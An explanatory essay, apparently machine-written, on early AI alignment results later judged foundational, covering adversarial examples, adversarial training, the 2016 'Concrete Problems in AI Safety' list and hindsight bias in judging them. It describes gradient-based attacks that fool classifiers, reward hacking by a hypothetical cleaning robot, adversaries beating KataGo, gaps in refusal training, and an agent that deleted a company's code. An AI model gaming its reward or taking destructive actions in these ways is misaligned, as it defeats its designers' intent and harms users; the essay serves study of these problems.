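# Early AI alignment results that were later judged foundational

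## What it means for an early result to become foundational

AI alignment is the work of making an AI system pursue what its designers or users intend. Many of the field's current training methods, tools for looking inside a network, and terms go back to about a dozen papers and blog posts published between 2013 and 2022. Several of them looked modest when they came out. One described a method that worked on video games, another an oddity of image classifiers, and another a problem that existing systems gave people little reason to worry about. Researchers now treat them as foundational, and how that happened bears on whether anyone can recognise such a result early.

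People define alignment in different ways, and the definition affects which results count. *AI Alignment* (2023), a broad survey of the field, defines the aim as making systems behave "in line with human intentions and values". In *Artificial Intelligence, Values and Alignment* (2020), the philosopher Iason Gabriel distinguishes intentions from values. A system can do exactly what a person intends and still do harm, because people's intentions can be irrational, misinformed or malicious. A system that works at superhuman speed also can't wait for instructions at every step, so it needs sound defaults for situations nobody foresaw. The meaning of "values" is unclear too. *Toward a Theory of Value in AI Alignment* (2026), an analysis of 94 alignment papers, argues that researchers have given too little scrutiny to what human values are and whose values should count.

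Paul Christiano, then at OpenAI, gives a much narrower definition in *Clarifying “AI Alignment”* (2018). He calls an AI system A aligned with an operator H when "A is trying to do what H wants it to do". An aligned system can therefore still make mistakes. In his example, the system goes to the store for apples because it thinks H likes them, when H really prefers oranges. Better knowledge would make the system a better assistant, but not more aligned. Christiano concedes that the definition is "extremely imprecise", partly because it is unclear how a word like "motive" applies to an AI system.

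On that strict reading, some of the field's foundations are hardly about alignment. An image classifier that labels a doctored photograph of a cat as a truck has made a mistake, but it wasn't pursuing a different goal. The wider definition, based on what designers and users intend, includes such results and fits how alignment researchers have used them. The terminology was also still changing at the time, and the earliest foundational papers are older than the terms people now use to discuss them. Christiano mentions that he used to call his problem "the AI control problem", after the philosopher Nick Bostrom, and changed the name when some people objected to it.

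All of these papers reported *partial results*, which solved or clarified part of a problem and left the rest open. For instance, a method for learning what people prefer doesn't settle what to do when people can't tell good work from bad. A result is *foundational* when later work depends on its method, vocabulary or research question. By this definition, a result can be foundational even if it is false or someone else could have found it.

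### Three meanings of "value"

Someone who calls an early result valuable may mean that later work uses it, that it turned out to be correct, or that it made a difference nobody else would have made. A result can be valuable in one of these senses and not the others. Suppose that in 2015 a student publishes a four-page note with a test that detects when an image classifier is guessing, and an explanation of why the test works. By 2025, two thousand papers have used the test. But in 2019 another group shows that the explanation is wrong and that the test works for an unrelated reason. Then a rival laboratory finds in its files a draft of the same test, written six weeks after the student's draft and dropped when her note came out. The note was very widely used, but its explanation was false, and it may only have made the test available six weeks sooner.

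That last quantity is *counterfactual impact*, the difference between what happened with a work and what would have happened without it. In *Examples of highly counterfactual discoveries*, a post on the forum LessWrong, John Wentworth (2024) writes that a discovery probably didn't have much counterfactual impact if someone else would have made it shortly afterwards. He advises researchers who want such impact to study discoveries that nobody else was close to making.

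It is hard to know which discoveries had counterfactual impact. A commenter on Wentworth's post points out that one can only really verify that nobody else was close to a discovery if the world then neglected it for a long time, as it neglected Gregor Mendel's laws of inheritance. But several scientists rediscovered those laws decades later, so genetics might have developed in much the same way without him. Evidence that a discovery was ahead of its time therefore tends also to be evidence that it didn't change much. When others took up a discovery quickly, as they did with the work of Einstein and of Claude Shannon, the founder of information theory, competitors may have been only a little way behind. Alignment results mostly have this second problem, since the field's whole history spans little more than a decade. Of the three kinds of value, counterfactual impact is the hardest to judge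 confidently from the record.

### The machine learning behind the cases

A *neural network* is a mathematical function with many adjustable numbers, called *weights*. A network can have up to trillions of them, according to *Math for AI safety* (2026). The function is a chain of *layers*, in which each layer's output is the next layer's input. A basic layer takes a list of numbers *x* and computes σ(W*x* + b). It multiplies *x* by a grid of weights W, adds a list of weights b, and applies a fixed nonlinear function σ to each resulting number, for example one that turns negative numbers into zero. The values the network computes on a given input are its *activations*. They change with every input, while the weights stay fixed after training.

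Training needs a *loss*, a number that measures how badly the network did on an example. Gradient descent calculates which small change to each weight would lower the loss, makes those changes, and repeats this an enormous number of times. People choose the data and the loss, but nobody writes the rules that the network ends up following. Christiano thinks it is a mistake to assume that a trained system pursues whatever its training optimised. He notes that evolution optimised humans for reproductive fitness, but it would be wrong to conclude that humans are motivated to maximise it.

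In *reinforcement learning*, the network controls an agent that acts, for example in a game or through a robot arm. A *reward function* scores what happens. The *policy* is the part of the agent that chooses its actions, and training adjusts it to earn more reward. This works well when someone can write the reward function, as with points in a video game, but nobody knows how to write one for "write an honest summary of this book". One response is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), in which people judge samples of behaviour, a second network (the reward model) learns to predict their judgments, and its scores serve as the reward.

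A *language model* is a network trained to predict the next token of a text, where a token is a word or part of a word. Given "The capital of France is", it assigns a probability to every possible next token. The usual loss is −log *p*, where *p* is the probability the model gave to the actual next token. The loss is near zero when *p* is near one and grows without limit as *p* approaches zero.

Most current language models are *transformers*. A transformer keeps a list of numbers for each token, called the *residual stream*, and every layer reads from it and adds to it. If *x* is the stream before a layer and f is the computation inside the layer, the stream afterwards is *x* + f(*x*). Attention layers can also read the streams at other positions, which is how information about "France" reaches the position where the model has to produce "Paris". After the last layer, the model converts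 the stream into probabilities. Researchers trying to explain networks from the inside often look for *features* in these numbers. A feature is a property of the input, such as "this passage is in French", that the network seems to represent. Each feature is a hypothesis about the network that researchers then have to test.

### How a result gains value after publication

An early result can become foundational because models improve enough for its method to work. Having two AI systems argue in front of a human judge, for example, isn't much use until AI systems can argue. Sometimes other people build on the result, as when a quick trick in a blog post becomes a standard tool because it was easy to copy. And sometimes a problem that was speculative when the paper named it starts to occur in practice.

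The difference matters for early recognition because readers at the time would have had to predict different things. To see the value of a method that needed better models, they had to forecast how fast models would improve, which is mostly a judgment about the rest of the field and only slightly about the paper. Seeing the value of a tool meant guessing what colleagues would find convenient, and the same people are unlikely to be good at both kinds of prediction.

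### Why the evidence has to come from the time

Anyone who looks back at these papers now knows which ones became influential, and that knowledge distorts judgment. In *Hindsight ≠ foresight*, the psychologist Baruch Fischhoff (1975, reprinted 2003) gave students a passage of about 150 words on an obscure event, such as the war between the British and the Gurkhas of Nepal that began in 1814, and asked how likely each of four outcomes had been. Some students saw only the passage. Others also read a final sentence saying which outcome had happened, though for most of these groups it was false. In all 24 comparisons, students who had read an outcome rated it as more likely than those who hadn't, by 10.8 percentage points on average. In one comparison, students told that the British had won put the likelihood of a British victory at 57%, compared with 34% among those not told an outcome.

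The students also judged the evidence differently depending on which outcome they believed. Those who believed that the British had won thought it was important that British officers "learned caution only after sharp reverses", while the others thought this detail was fairly minor. A historian of research does something similar when they give weight to the one sentence in an old paper's discussion section that correctly predicted what came later.

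Fischhoff told a new group to answer as they would have without knowing the outcome, but this helped very little, and the shift was still 9.2 points. He asked another group to guess how other students who didn't know the outcome had answered, and the shift was 8.7 points. This second task is very close to deciding whether a paper's first readers should have seen its importance.

The effect may be less reliable than its fame suggests. FORRT's *Hindsight is not equal to foresight*, an entry in an online atlas of replications, lists three attempts to repeat the 1975 study. A 2021 replication of the second experiment, with 890 participants, found a substantial bias of 0.60 standard deviations. Attempts in 2024 and 2025, which both added measures of depressive symptoms, failed. The size of the bias in any particular judgment is therefore uncertain. But the precaution against it takes little effort,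 and people could lose a fair amount by skipping it. *Fifty Years of Hindsight Bias Research* (2025) describes the bias as a kind of overconfidence that leaves people badly prepared for future surprises because the past seems to have held none.

Ordinary citation habits can reinforce the bias. *Positive AI* (2023), a paper on designing AI for wellbeing, presents RLHF as a success in aligning language models and cites only a 2017 paper for it. That paper's main experiments were on simulated robots and Atari games. Someone who knew the 2017 paper only through such citations would think its use for chatbots had been obvious from the start.

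Foundational results are also successes by definition, and studying only successes can mislead. Geddes (1990), in *How the Cases You Choose Affect the Answers You Get*, gives an example from political science. Scholars trying to explain why some developing countries grew so fast looked at Taiwan, South Korea, Singapore, Brazil and Mexico, saw that all five tightly controlled organised labour, and concluded that repressing labour helps growth. Geddes scored a much larger set of countries on a four-point scale of repression and compared the scores with growth from 1960 to 1982. Repression accounted for 56% of the variation in growth among East Asian countries alone, but only 7% in the full set, where the slope was slightly negative. Slow-growing countries repressed labour about as often as fast-growing ones did. She notes that such a simple test can't show the theory to be false, but it does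 show that the original cases were not evidence for it.

If every foundational alignment result had a simple method and a memorable name, we still couldn't say that these traits explained their success without checking how many forgotten papers shared them. Any general lesson therefore requires a comparison with results that did not become foundational. Geddes notes that studying only successes can still explain the differences among them, such as why one took off in a year and another took five.

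Both problems are reasons to rely on documents whose writers didn't yet know the outcome. These include the limitations that researchers admitted in the paper itself, reviews and newsletter summaries from the following months, comments under a blog post, and early citation counts, which can also be used to compute a formal measure of delayed recognition. These records have gaps because people who found a paper pointless seldom wrote that down. A lack of comment can mean either that readers saw no value in the result or that hardly anyone had read it. Later recollections can help establish who did what, but they are weak evidence of how promising a result looked at the time.

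The cases run as follows, by the year in which each first appeared in the form that later work took up.

| Year | Result | What it offered at the time |
|---|---|---|
| 2013 | Adversarial examples | Tiny deliberate changes to a picture that make an image classifier mislabel it |
| 2016 | List of concrete safety problems | Five safety problems, stated so that machine learning researchers could work on them |
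| 2017 | Learning from human preferences | Agents trained on people's choices between pairs of short clips of behaviour |
| 2018 | Debate and amplification | Proposals for supervising AI systems on questions too hard for people to judge unaided |
| 2018 | Reward modeling agenda | A research plan for learning the reward from people and extending it to harder tasks |
| 2019 | Human feedback on language models | The preference method applied to the writing of text |
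| 2020 | Circuits | Connected features in image networks that carry out identifiable computations |
| 2020 | Logit lens | A way to read a language model's provisional next-token guess at each layer |
| 2021 | Goal misgeneralization | Experiments on a failure that researchers had described in theory in 2019 |
| 2021 | Induction heads | A small mechanism in transformers that continues repeated patterns in a text |
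| 2022 | Superposition | A toy model of how a network stores more features than it has dimensions |

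## Adversarial examples, from image classifiers in 2013 to alignment

An adversarial example is an input that someone has deliberately changed slightly to make a model get it wrong. Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013) introduced the term in *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, which described two properties. Adversarial examples were the second, and the first was about what single units in a network represent. Researchers had been interpreting a unit by looking for what the images that activated it most had in common. Szegedy and colleagues did the same with random combinations of units and found that the images had just as much in common.

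The second property was that a small change to an image could make a network mislabel it. *Intriguing properties of neural networks* found such changes by reversing the training setup, keeping the weights fixed and adjusting the image. Given an image *x* and a wrong label *l*, the aim was to find the smallest change *r* that makes the network label *x* + *r* as *l*. An exact solution is hard to compute, so the paper instead minimised c|*r*| + loss(*x* + *r*, *l*), where c sets how heavily the size of the change counts. This worked for every image and network tested. AlexNet, a leading image classifier of the time, labelled a whole column of altered photographs in one figure "ostrich", and the average change was about 0.0065 on a scale where pixel values run from 0 to 1.

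Random noise causes far fewer errors than adversarial changes do. On handwritten digits, adversarial changes averaging 0.058 made one small network misclassify every image, while random noise of 0.1 caused it no errors. Even when the noise was so heavy that people could hardly read the digits, a network classified about half of them correctly.

The changes also carried over to other networks. Szegedy and colleagues split 60,000 digit images into two halves and trained separate networks on each. They computed changes for a network trained on the first half and scaled them up to 0.1. These changes gave a network trained on the second half an error rate of 43%, compared with 2.7% for random noise of the same size. So the weakness couldn't just be an accident of one training run. They suggested that adversarial inputs might be too rare to turn up in a test set yet close to every image in it,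 much as rational numbers are rare among the real numbers yet close to every one of them. But they said they didn't understand how common such inputs were.

### Why tiny changes add up

In *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014) proposed a simpler explanation, that deep networks were vulnerable because they were too linear. Other researchers had blamed the networks' extreme nonlinearity.

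A linear model multiplies each input number by a weight and adds up the results, giving **w**·**x**. Adding a change **η** to the input moves the output by **w**·**η**. If no pixel may change by more than ε, the output moves most when every pixel changes by exactly ε, up where its weight is positive and down where it is negative. With *n* input numbers and an average absolute weight of *m*, the output then moves by ε*mn*. This effect grows with *n* even though the limit on each pixel stays the same.

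Suppose ε is 0.007 and the average weight is 0.01. With ten input numbers, the output moves by 0.0007, which is negligible. With the 150,528 input numbers of a 224 by 224 pixel colour image, it moves by about 10.5. If the output is the logarithm of the odds between two labels, that turns odds of 1,000 to 1 against a label into about 38 to 1 in favour of it. Random changes of the same size mostly cancel out, so their typical effect grows only with the square root of *n*. Here it would be about 0.03 if the weights are all of similar size.

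The same idea gives a fast method for deep networks, even though they aren't single weighted sums. The method computes how the loss changes with each pixel, then moves every pixel by ε in the direction that raises the loss. This takes one gradient calculation, whereas the 2013 method needed a long optimisation. The best-known demonstration used ε = 0.007, about the smallest step that an ordinary 8-bit image file can record. *Convolutional neural networks*, an overview for radiologists that reprints the picture, reports that the network labelled the original photograph "panda" with 57.7% confidence and the altered one, which looks the same to a person, "gibbon" with 99.3%.

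Linearity could also explain why changes that fool one network also fool others. If networks trained on the same task all roughly resemble the same linear classifier, a change that lines up with one network's weights will line up with another's. When a deep network and a simple linear one both misclassified an altered digit, they chose the same wrong label 84.6% of the time.

The explanation has not held up well. Its main assumption is that a network is linear in the region around a given picture, which would put the original and the altered picture on the same linear piece of the network's function. *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (2019) tested this and found that they lay on different pieces, and that the function bent more often in the adversarial direction than in a random one. The theory had stayed popular largely because the attack worked so well, but the attack's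 success is weak support because a rough estimate of the slope is enough to find a harmful direction. The arithmetic still shows how small changes can add up in a large input, but it doesn't fully explain what happens in real networks.

### A curiosity, a security problem and a safety problem

Slides from a reading group meeting at Carnegie Mellon University on 13 November 2014 record an early reaction. The presenter posted them in 2019 as *Notes on "Intriguing Properties of Neural Networks", and two other papers (2014)*. The group treated adversarial examples as a scientific puzzle. One participant wondered whether they were a generic effect of very high dimensions, where most points lie close to some boundary. The presenter wanted someone to try the same thing on an older kind of classifier. Nobody in the notes mentions attackers or AI safety. But under the heading "be careful what you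 wish for", the presenter speculated that the network was doing exactly what its designers had built it to do, because training rewards good performance only on the images it samples, not in the gaps between them. An alignment researcher today would describe the problem in a fairly similar way.

Other readers dismissed the result because such inputs hardly ever occur by chance. In *Deep Learning Adversarial Examples*, an article for the website KDnuggets, Goodfellow agreed that they were rare but gave two reasons to care about them. Training on adversarial examples could improve accuracy on ordinary images, and some systems, such as spam filters, face real adversaries. In the 2014 experiments, such training had modestly lowered one network's error rate on unaltered digits, from 0.94% to 0.84%. The security argument attracted more interest, and Goodfellow (2018) summarised the state of defences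 in *Defense Against the Dark Arts*, a keynote at a workshop on deep learning security.

*Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei, Olah and colleagues, 2016) listed distributional shift, where a system meets inputs unlike its training data, among five practical safety problems. In February 2017, OpenAI's *Attacking machine learning with adversarial examples*, which Goodfellow co-wrote, called adversarial examples "a concrete problem in AI safety". The post acknowledged that people usually associate AI safety with agents much more intelligent than humans, but argued that simple existing algorithms already behaved in ways their designers didn't intend, so researchers could start working on the problem immediately. *Adversarial attacks on neural network policies*, which OpenAI published the same month, extended the finding from classifiers to agents by showing that small changes to what a trained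 agent observed made it perform much worse.

These arguments all relied on much the same experiments, but people came to think the result mattered for a different purpose. A reader in 2014 who saw only a small gain in accuracy wasn't misreading the evidence available at the time.

### Training against the worst case

Goodfellow and colleagues also popularised a remedy, *adversarial training*. At each step they generated new adversarial versions of the training images and trained the network on these along with the originals. Error on adversarial digits fell from 89.4% to 17.9%, whereas adding random noise to the training images instead left it at 86% to 90%. When the adversarially trained network misclassified an adversarial digit, its average confidence was still 81.4%. It had also been trained against only one fast method of attack.

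In 2017 Madry and colleagues, in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, restated this as a single optimisation problem:

min over θ of E[ max over δ in Δ of L(θ, *x* + δ, *y*) ]

θ stands for the network's weights, *x* for an image, *y* for its correct label and L for the loss. Δ is the set of changes the attacker may make, such as moving each pixel by at most ε. The inner part finds the change that raises the current network's loss the most. The outer part adjusts the weights to lower the loss on the changed images, averaged over the data (E). Ordinary training is the special case in which Δ contains only "no change". The inner search cannot be solved exactly for a deep network, so in practice the attacker takes several small gradient steps and moves back to the nearest permitted point whenever a step leaves Δ.

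The formula made the goal precise and the limits of any success obvious. The published abstract claims protection against "a well-defined class of adversaries". A network trained against changes of up to ε per pixel has no guarantee against larger changes or a rotated picture.

*Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research* (2018), by Justin Gilmer and colleagues, objected that researchers cited security to justify their work but studied rules for attackers that matched few actual threats. It argued that anyone who studies a set of rules in the name of security should give at least one convincing example of a situation where those rules apply. The rule that an attacker's changes must be invisible is hard to justify this way. A spammer, for example, needs a message that gets through the filter and still sells something, and has no reason to keep it almost identical to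 an innocent message.

One reply was that there are reasons besides security to study worst cases. *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (2019) argues that researchers need a threat model (a statement of the attacker's goals, knowledge and abilities) even when they have no real attacker in mind, because without one nobody can show that a claimed defence has failed. Madry and colleagues had likewise presented their narrow guarantee as a stepping stone towards fully resistant models. These replies justify small perturbations as a test problem, but they don't answer Gilmer's complaint about security claims. They also rest on the assumption that methods that work on the test problem will carry over to harder ones, which nobody had shown as of 2018.

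### Features that predict but are not robust

Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues gave the most influential later explanation in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* (2019). They argued that networks are vulnerable because they learn patterns that really do predict the label, but that people can't see and an attacker can easily reverse.

Their definitions make this exact. Let the label *y* be +1 for a dog and −1 for a cat, and let a feature *f* be any function that turns an image *x* into a number. The feature is *useful* if *y*·*f*(*x*) is positive on average. It is *robust* if the average stays positive after an attacker makes the worst permitted change to each image. Suppose the average is 0.8 for ear shape and the attacker can lower it by 0.1. Ear shape is then useful and robust. If the average is 0.2 for a faint texture and the attacker can lower it by 0.5, the texture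 is useful but not robust. Ordinary training favors ear shape only because it predicts better, and the trained classifier will use both features.

To test the idea, Ilyas and colleagues built a training set whose labels look wrong to people. They took each image in CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small pictures in ten classes, and chose a new class at random. They altered the image slightly until an ordinary classifier assigned it to that class, then changed the label to match. A picture that still clearly showed a dog might now be labelled "cat". They trained a new network on these images alone and tested it on unaltered, correctly labelled ones. It got 63.3% right, compared with 10% for guessing and 95.3% for a network trained normally.

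Gabriel Goh, then at OpenAI, found that a small amount of visible information had leaked into the new labels. A stricter version of the experiment largely answers this concern. Ilyas and colleagues gave all images from a given class the same new label, so anything the network learned from visible features would lead it to the wrong answer in the test. The network still classified 43.7% of the test images correctly. In a companion experiment, they rebuilt the images to keep mainly the features that an adversarially trained network used, and ordinary training on those images produced a fairly robust classifier. The vulnerability therefore depends on the data as well as the training method.

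Adversarial examples may not all arise this way. Ilyas and colleagues noted that Preetum Nakkiran had constructed some that don't use such features. He and Goh both took part in the published debate, *A Discussion of Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* (Engstrom, Gilmer and colleagues, 2019). *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal* (2026) calls these cases "adversarial bugs" and treats them as blind spots of one particular set of weights. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features* (2023) questions how useful the hidden features are, since a network should be able to learn good general representations from them if they were as informative as ordinary ones. Researchers have also proposed superposition, the overlap of features inside a network, as a possible cause.

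The 2019 result matters for alignment even as a partial explanation. The designers wanted a network that recognises dogs by the features that make them look like dogs. But the loss measured only whether the labels were correct, and the network learned to produce correct labels using patterns nobody had thought to exclude.

### From pictures to reward models and Go

In reinforcement learning from human feedback, this problem can arise without an attacker. Training the policy is in effect a search for inputs that the reward model, itself a neural network, scores highly, much as the 2013 method searched over pixels. If some behaviour earns a high score for reasons that people would reject, training will tend to find it, which is one way reward hacking arises. The policy isn't limited to tiny changes, so Gilmer's objection has little force here, and defences that cover only tiny changes don't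 help much.

Adversarial training entered alignment proposals because a system that fails disastrously in one case out of a million can still have an excellent average loss. Christiano and others proposed having people or other AI systems search for situations in which a system would behave unacceptably, and then training it on those. This is the same min-max problem, with situations in place of pixel changes. It is much harder, because nobody can specify the set of relevant situations the way Madry and colleagues specified Δ, and some situations, such as a real opportunity to cause a catastrophe, are difficult to stage convincingly.

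Go provides evidence that such weaknesses do not disappear as systems become more capable. In 2022 Tony Wang, Adam Gleave and colleagues trained an opponent specifically to beat KataGo, a program far stronger than any human player. The opponent won most of its games by steering KataGo into positions that it misjudged, although human amateurs could easily beat the opponent itself. People could also learn the strategy and win with it. Later training to remove the weakness helped against the known strategy, but newly trained opponents still found ways to win. Go is a narrow setting, but KataGo's losses cannot be blamed on a lack of general skill at the game.

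Language models that companies have trained to refuse harmful requests show a similar gap, since users keep finding inputs for which that training fails.

### Recognition without a solution

In 2024, *Intriguing properties of neural networks* was the runner-up for the first Test of Time award from the International Conference on Learning Representations (ICLR), which covered papers from its 2013 and 2014 meetings. ICLR credited the paper with helping to "spawn the area of adversarial attacks" and of defences against them. The award is good evidence that the paper was widely used, but not that the field would have developed differently without it. Ilyas and colleagues cite both this paper and a 2013 paper by Battista Biggio and others for the discovery of adversarial examples, so the field would probably have learned of the problem at about the same time anyway.

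Defences have a poor record. *Adversarial Alignment for LLMs Requires Simpler, Reproducible, and More Measurable Objectives* (2025) reports that later studies broke more than 50 defences that had appeared at leading machine learning venues. The usual reason was that the original tests had not included an attacker who adapted to the defence. Public leaderboards with fixed rules then made comparisons more reliable, but *Evaluating the Evaluators* (2025) finds that the methods for judging attacks are still inconsistent. Because a weak attack makes any model look robust, the paper introduces a benchmark that ranks the attacks themselves.

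*Position* (2025) argues that research on adversarial attacks against language models is making no progress. It calls small image perturbations a "toy" problem and says that progress even there has been slow. It argues that success is harder to define for language models. "The model does nothing harmful" lacks the precision of "no pixel moves by more than ε". This is an opinion paper, but the history of broken defences supports its pessimism about images. *Adversarial Alignment for LLMs* warns that attacking a large language model takes so much computing time that outsiders may rarely check published defences, in which case a fall in the number of broken defences would be weak evidence that models had become more robust.

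## The 2016 list of concrete safety problems

Amodei and five colleagues from Google Brain, OpenAI, Stanford and Berkeley published *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* in June 2016. The paper listed five research problems about accidents. It reported no new results, whereas research on adversarial examples had started from an experimental result. They defined an accident as a case where a designer had a certain task in mind, but the system built for it produced harmful and unexpected results.

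"Concrete Problems in AI Safety" sorts five problems by what went wrong in the design. The designer may have written down the wrong objective, which leads to *negative side effects* and *reward hacking*. The designer may instead know the right objective but be unable to check often whether the system meets it, because each check takes too many resources. This is the problem of *scalable oversight*. Even with the right objective, the system may behave badly while it learns or because of its training data. This category includes *safe exploration* and *robustness to distributional shift*. The paper illustrates all five problems with a fictional office-cleaning robot.

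### Five ways for a cleaning robot to go wrong

A robot rewarded only for moving a box across a room will probably knock over a vase in its path. The designer can subtract reward for broken vases, but nobody can list everything in an office that a robot might damage. Amodei and colleagues therefore considered a general penalty on change. In its simplest form, the robot maximises R − λ·d(*s*, *s*₀), where R is the reward for the task, *s* is the present state of the room, *s*₀ is its state at the start, d measures the distance between the two, and λ sets the weight of the penalty. But if a colleague moves a chair, d increases, and the robot gains by putting the chair back. A better version compares the room with how it would look if the robot had done nothing. However, a robot carrying something heavy could cause harm by suddenly doing nothing, and the penalty still depends on how d measures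 change, since a spinning fan could count as constant or as constantly changing.

Reward hacking is scoring well without doing what the designer wanted. A robot that earns reward for seeing no mess can close its eyes, and one that earns reward for each mess it cleans can make more messes. In a subtler case, designers reward a robot for using bleach because cleaning well normally takes a lot of it, and the robot may pour the bleach down the drain. Amodei and colleagues argued that these failures have general causes, such as the robot's incomplete view of the office, so researchers could study them as a class rather than treat them as mistakes by individual designers. They also warned that adversarial examples could fool a learned reward function.

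In the scalable oversight example, a cleaning robot's real objective might be how happy the user would be after inspecting the office for a few hours, but nobody has time to do that for every training example. Visible dirt is much quicker to check, but the robot can score well on that measure by hiding the mess under a rug. The paper suggested studying agents that see their reward in only a small share of episodes, though researchers judge them on all episodes. Such an agent would have to learn which easily observed signs predict the real reward, and when.

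Safe exploration matters because a learning robot has to try things whose results it doesn't know. A cleaning robot should experiment with mopping strategies but shouldn't put a wet mop in an electrical outlet. Engineers can guard against the dangers they know of, for example by making a robot helicopter climb whenever it gets too close to the ground. This gets harder as the number of possible disasters grows. Researchers had already studied safe exploration more than the other four problems.

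Under distributional shift, a robot that has never seen a pet may try to wash one with soap. The more worrying failures are silent ones, in which the system is wrong but highly confident. One existing remedy weights each training example *x* by p\*(*x*)/p₀(*x*), its probability in use divided by its probability in training. If noisy recordings make up 2% of a speech system's training data but 40% of what it hears in use, each noisy example gets a weight of 20. The method assumes that the relation between inputs and correct answers has stayed the same. Designers can't test this without labelled data from the new setting, which they usually lack.

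### What a list without results could add

Many of the ideas were older. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) and Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute had worked on several of them, though mostly as philosophy or abstract theory, and two of the six researchers had already written about AI safety informally. The paper was new mainly because it proposed experiments for every problem that a machine learning group could start immediately. One placed an agent in a toy room where it had to move a block among vases whose positions changed every time, to test whether it would learn to avoid them without being told to. Another gave an agent its reward in a random 10% of episodes, to test whether it could still learn almost as fast. A third was to build a speech recogniser that detects when it is uncertain about noisy or accented speech.

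This made the worry testable. Researchers could soon check whether a penalty on change reduces the number of broken vases, which they couldn't do for the claim that a superintelligent system might pursue its goal at people's expense. They could also take part without believing in superintelligence. Amodei and colleagues thought that extreme scenarios weren't needed to discuss accidents and tended to make the discussion imprecise. The drawback is that success in a toy room is only weak evidence about a powerful system. The paper acknowledged this, treating toy rooms as a first step and transfer to entirely new applications as the eventual test.

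### Reception in 2016 and 2017

The paper's contributors described it modestly. Olah (2016), in *Bringing Precision to the AI Safety Discussion*, called the five problems "minor issues today" that would be important for future systems. OpenAI's *Concrete AI safety problems* (2016) called them very practical and said people were already building some of them into OpenAI Gym, a toolkit of environments for testing reinforcement learning agents.

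Some reporters joked about the paper's cleaning robot. Gizmodo Australia wrote that Google was looking out for grandma's vase, and Splinter's *Google scientists are tackling the most dangerous AI out there* introduced cleaning robots as "our most dire artificial intelligence threat". Splinter also called the paper "a refreshing break" from fears it considered far-fetched, including superintelligence. eWeek's *Google Researchers Explore Ways to Ensure Safety of Future AI Systems* covered the paper without jokes and repeated Olah's view that the problems would grow.

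The day after OpenAI's announcement, Krakovna (2016), in *New AI Safety Research Agenda From Google Brain*, called the paper a "milestone" and thought it relevant to long-term as well as near-term safety. She had given detailed feedback on the paper, so she wasn't a typical reader. A November 2017 summary on Adrian Colyer's blog described simply being more aware of what might go wrong as very valuable.

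Other researchers doubted that long-term safety deserved any attention. *Notes on the Safety in Artificial Intelligence conference* describes a meeting where speakers cared about self-driving cars and healthcare, and the general belief was that human control of AI wasn't a serious long-term issue. People with that view would still have found a list that pointed towards more powerful agents partly speculative. A familiar version of the objection compared AI safety to worrying about overpopulation on Mars. The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with risks from powerful technologies, raised this objection in an interview with Amodei and called his paper well received.

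Researchers who feared superintelligence had reason to find the list too near-term, because a system smarter than its designers may fail in ways that no cleaning robot would. The evidence that they did is indirect. At a 2016 conference, Taylor's talk *Using Machine Learning to Address AI Risk* presented a separate MIRI agenda about future general systems, on the assumption that these might resemble the machine learning of the day. Taylor chose different problems but wasn't attacking the list. Her talk suggests that machine learning researchers would have had some such agenda fairly soon even without *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*. According to eWeek, DeepMind and Oxford had also announced joint work on a "kill switch" for AI systems about two weeks before the list appeared.

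### The objection from real accidents

In *Concrete Problems in AI Safety, Revisited*, Raji and Dobbe (2024) took three of the list's five problems, found real incidents that seemed to fit each one, and asked what had actually gone wrong.

The example for safe exploration was cars that companies were testing or improving on public roads. In two fatal crashes, a safety mechanism existed but people didn't use it properly. In March 2018 an Uber test car killed a woman crossing outside a crosswalk in Tempe, Arizona. Its software had failed to identify her as a pedestrian, and the operator had been looking at a phone. Uber's managers had a system for reviewing operators' behavior but rarely used it, and the US National Transportation Safety Board blamed an "inadequate safety culture". In a 2016 Tesla crash in Florida, the driver could have overridden the autopilot but relied on it too much.

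Raji and Dobbe's example for scalable oversight was IBM Watson's cancer adviser, on which a Texas hospital spent $62 million over five years. Privacy law prevented the system from using patient records, so it learned from guidelines and journal articles. Its advice was often too general for doctors to use. It also couldn't adjust when a new drug changed lung cancer treatment on evidence from four patients. Their example for side effects was a lawsuit over private viewing records that Netflix had exposed in a contest to improve its recommendations. They concluded that safety research needs a *socio-technical* account, one that covers users, companies and affected people as well as the software.

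The criticism is partly a disagreement about scope. The 2016 list sorts failures by where they arise in the technical design and doesn't explain why a company released a faulty system. The Tempe crash can have both technical and managerial causes, since either better detection or attentive managers might have prevented it. The Netflix case is hardly an accident in the 2016 sense, and Amodei and colleagues explicitly left privacy to other research that they supported. The criticism applies much more strongly to readers who treat a list of technical problems as covering everything that makes AI unsafe.

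Later evidence supports that stronger version. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (Casper and Mindermann, 2026) summarises the views of more than 100 contributors from 13 countries. It reports that established methods could probably have prevented some recent incidents, and it calls for research into why organisations fail to apply them. *AI Safety is Stuck in Technical Terms* (Dobbe, 2025) similarly criticises the International AI Safety Report. *Unsafe at any AUC* (2026) extends the criticism to alignment research in general and argues that safety depends on the whole system of people, organisations and incentives. That may well be right, but organisations still need technical methods to apply.

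### The five problems by 2026

*Understanding and Avoiding AI Failures* (2021) still calls the 2016 list a "landmark", but by then researchers had grouped safety problems differently. In 2018 Ortega and Maini sorted them under *specification*, *robustness* and *assurance*, as *Open Questions in Creating Safe Open-ended AI* (2020) recounts. The 2016 list had no heading for assurance, which means understanding a system and keeping control of it. *The Ethics of Advanced AI Assistants* (2024) describes a later list by Hendrycks and others that also covers monitoring and the safety of the wider setting in which people use a system.

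Side effects first became a test problem in AI Safety Gridworlds, a set of small simulated environments from 2017. In one task, a safe agent avoids putting its surroundings into an irreversible state. The Singapore Consensus mentions side effects only briefly, as something that a good specification should prevent. For destructive agents, such as one that deleted a software company's code in July 2025, Casper and Mindermann suggest *sandboxing*, which limits what an agent can reach. Sandboxing is much less ambitious than a general measure of impact, but engineers can use it without solving the spinning fan problem.

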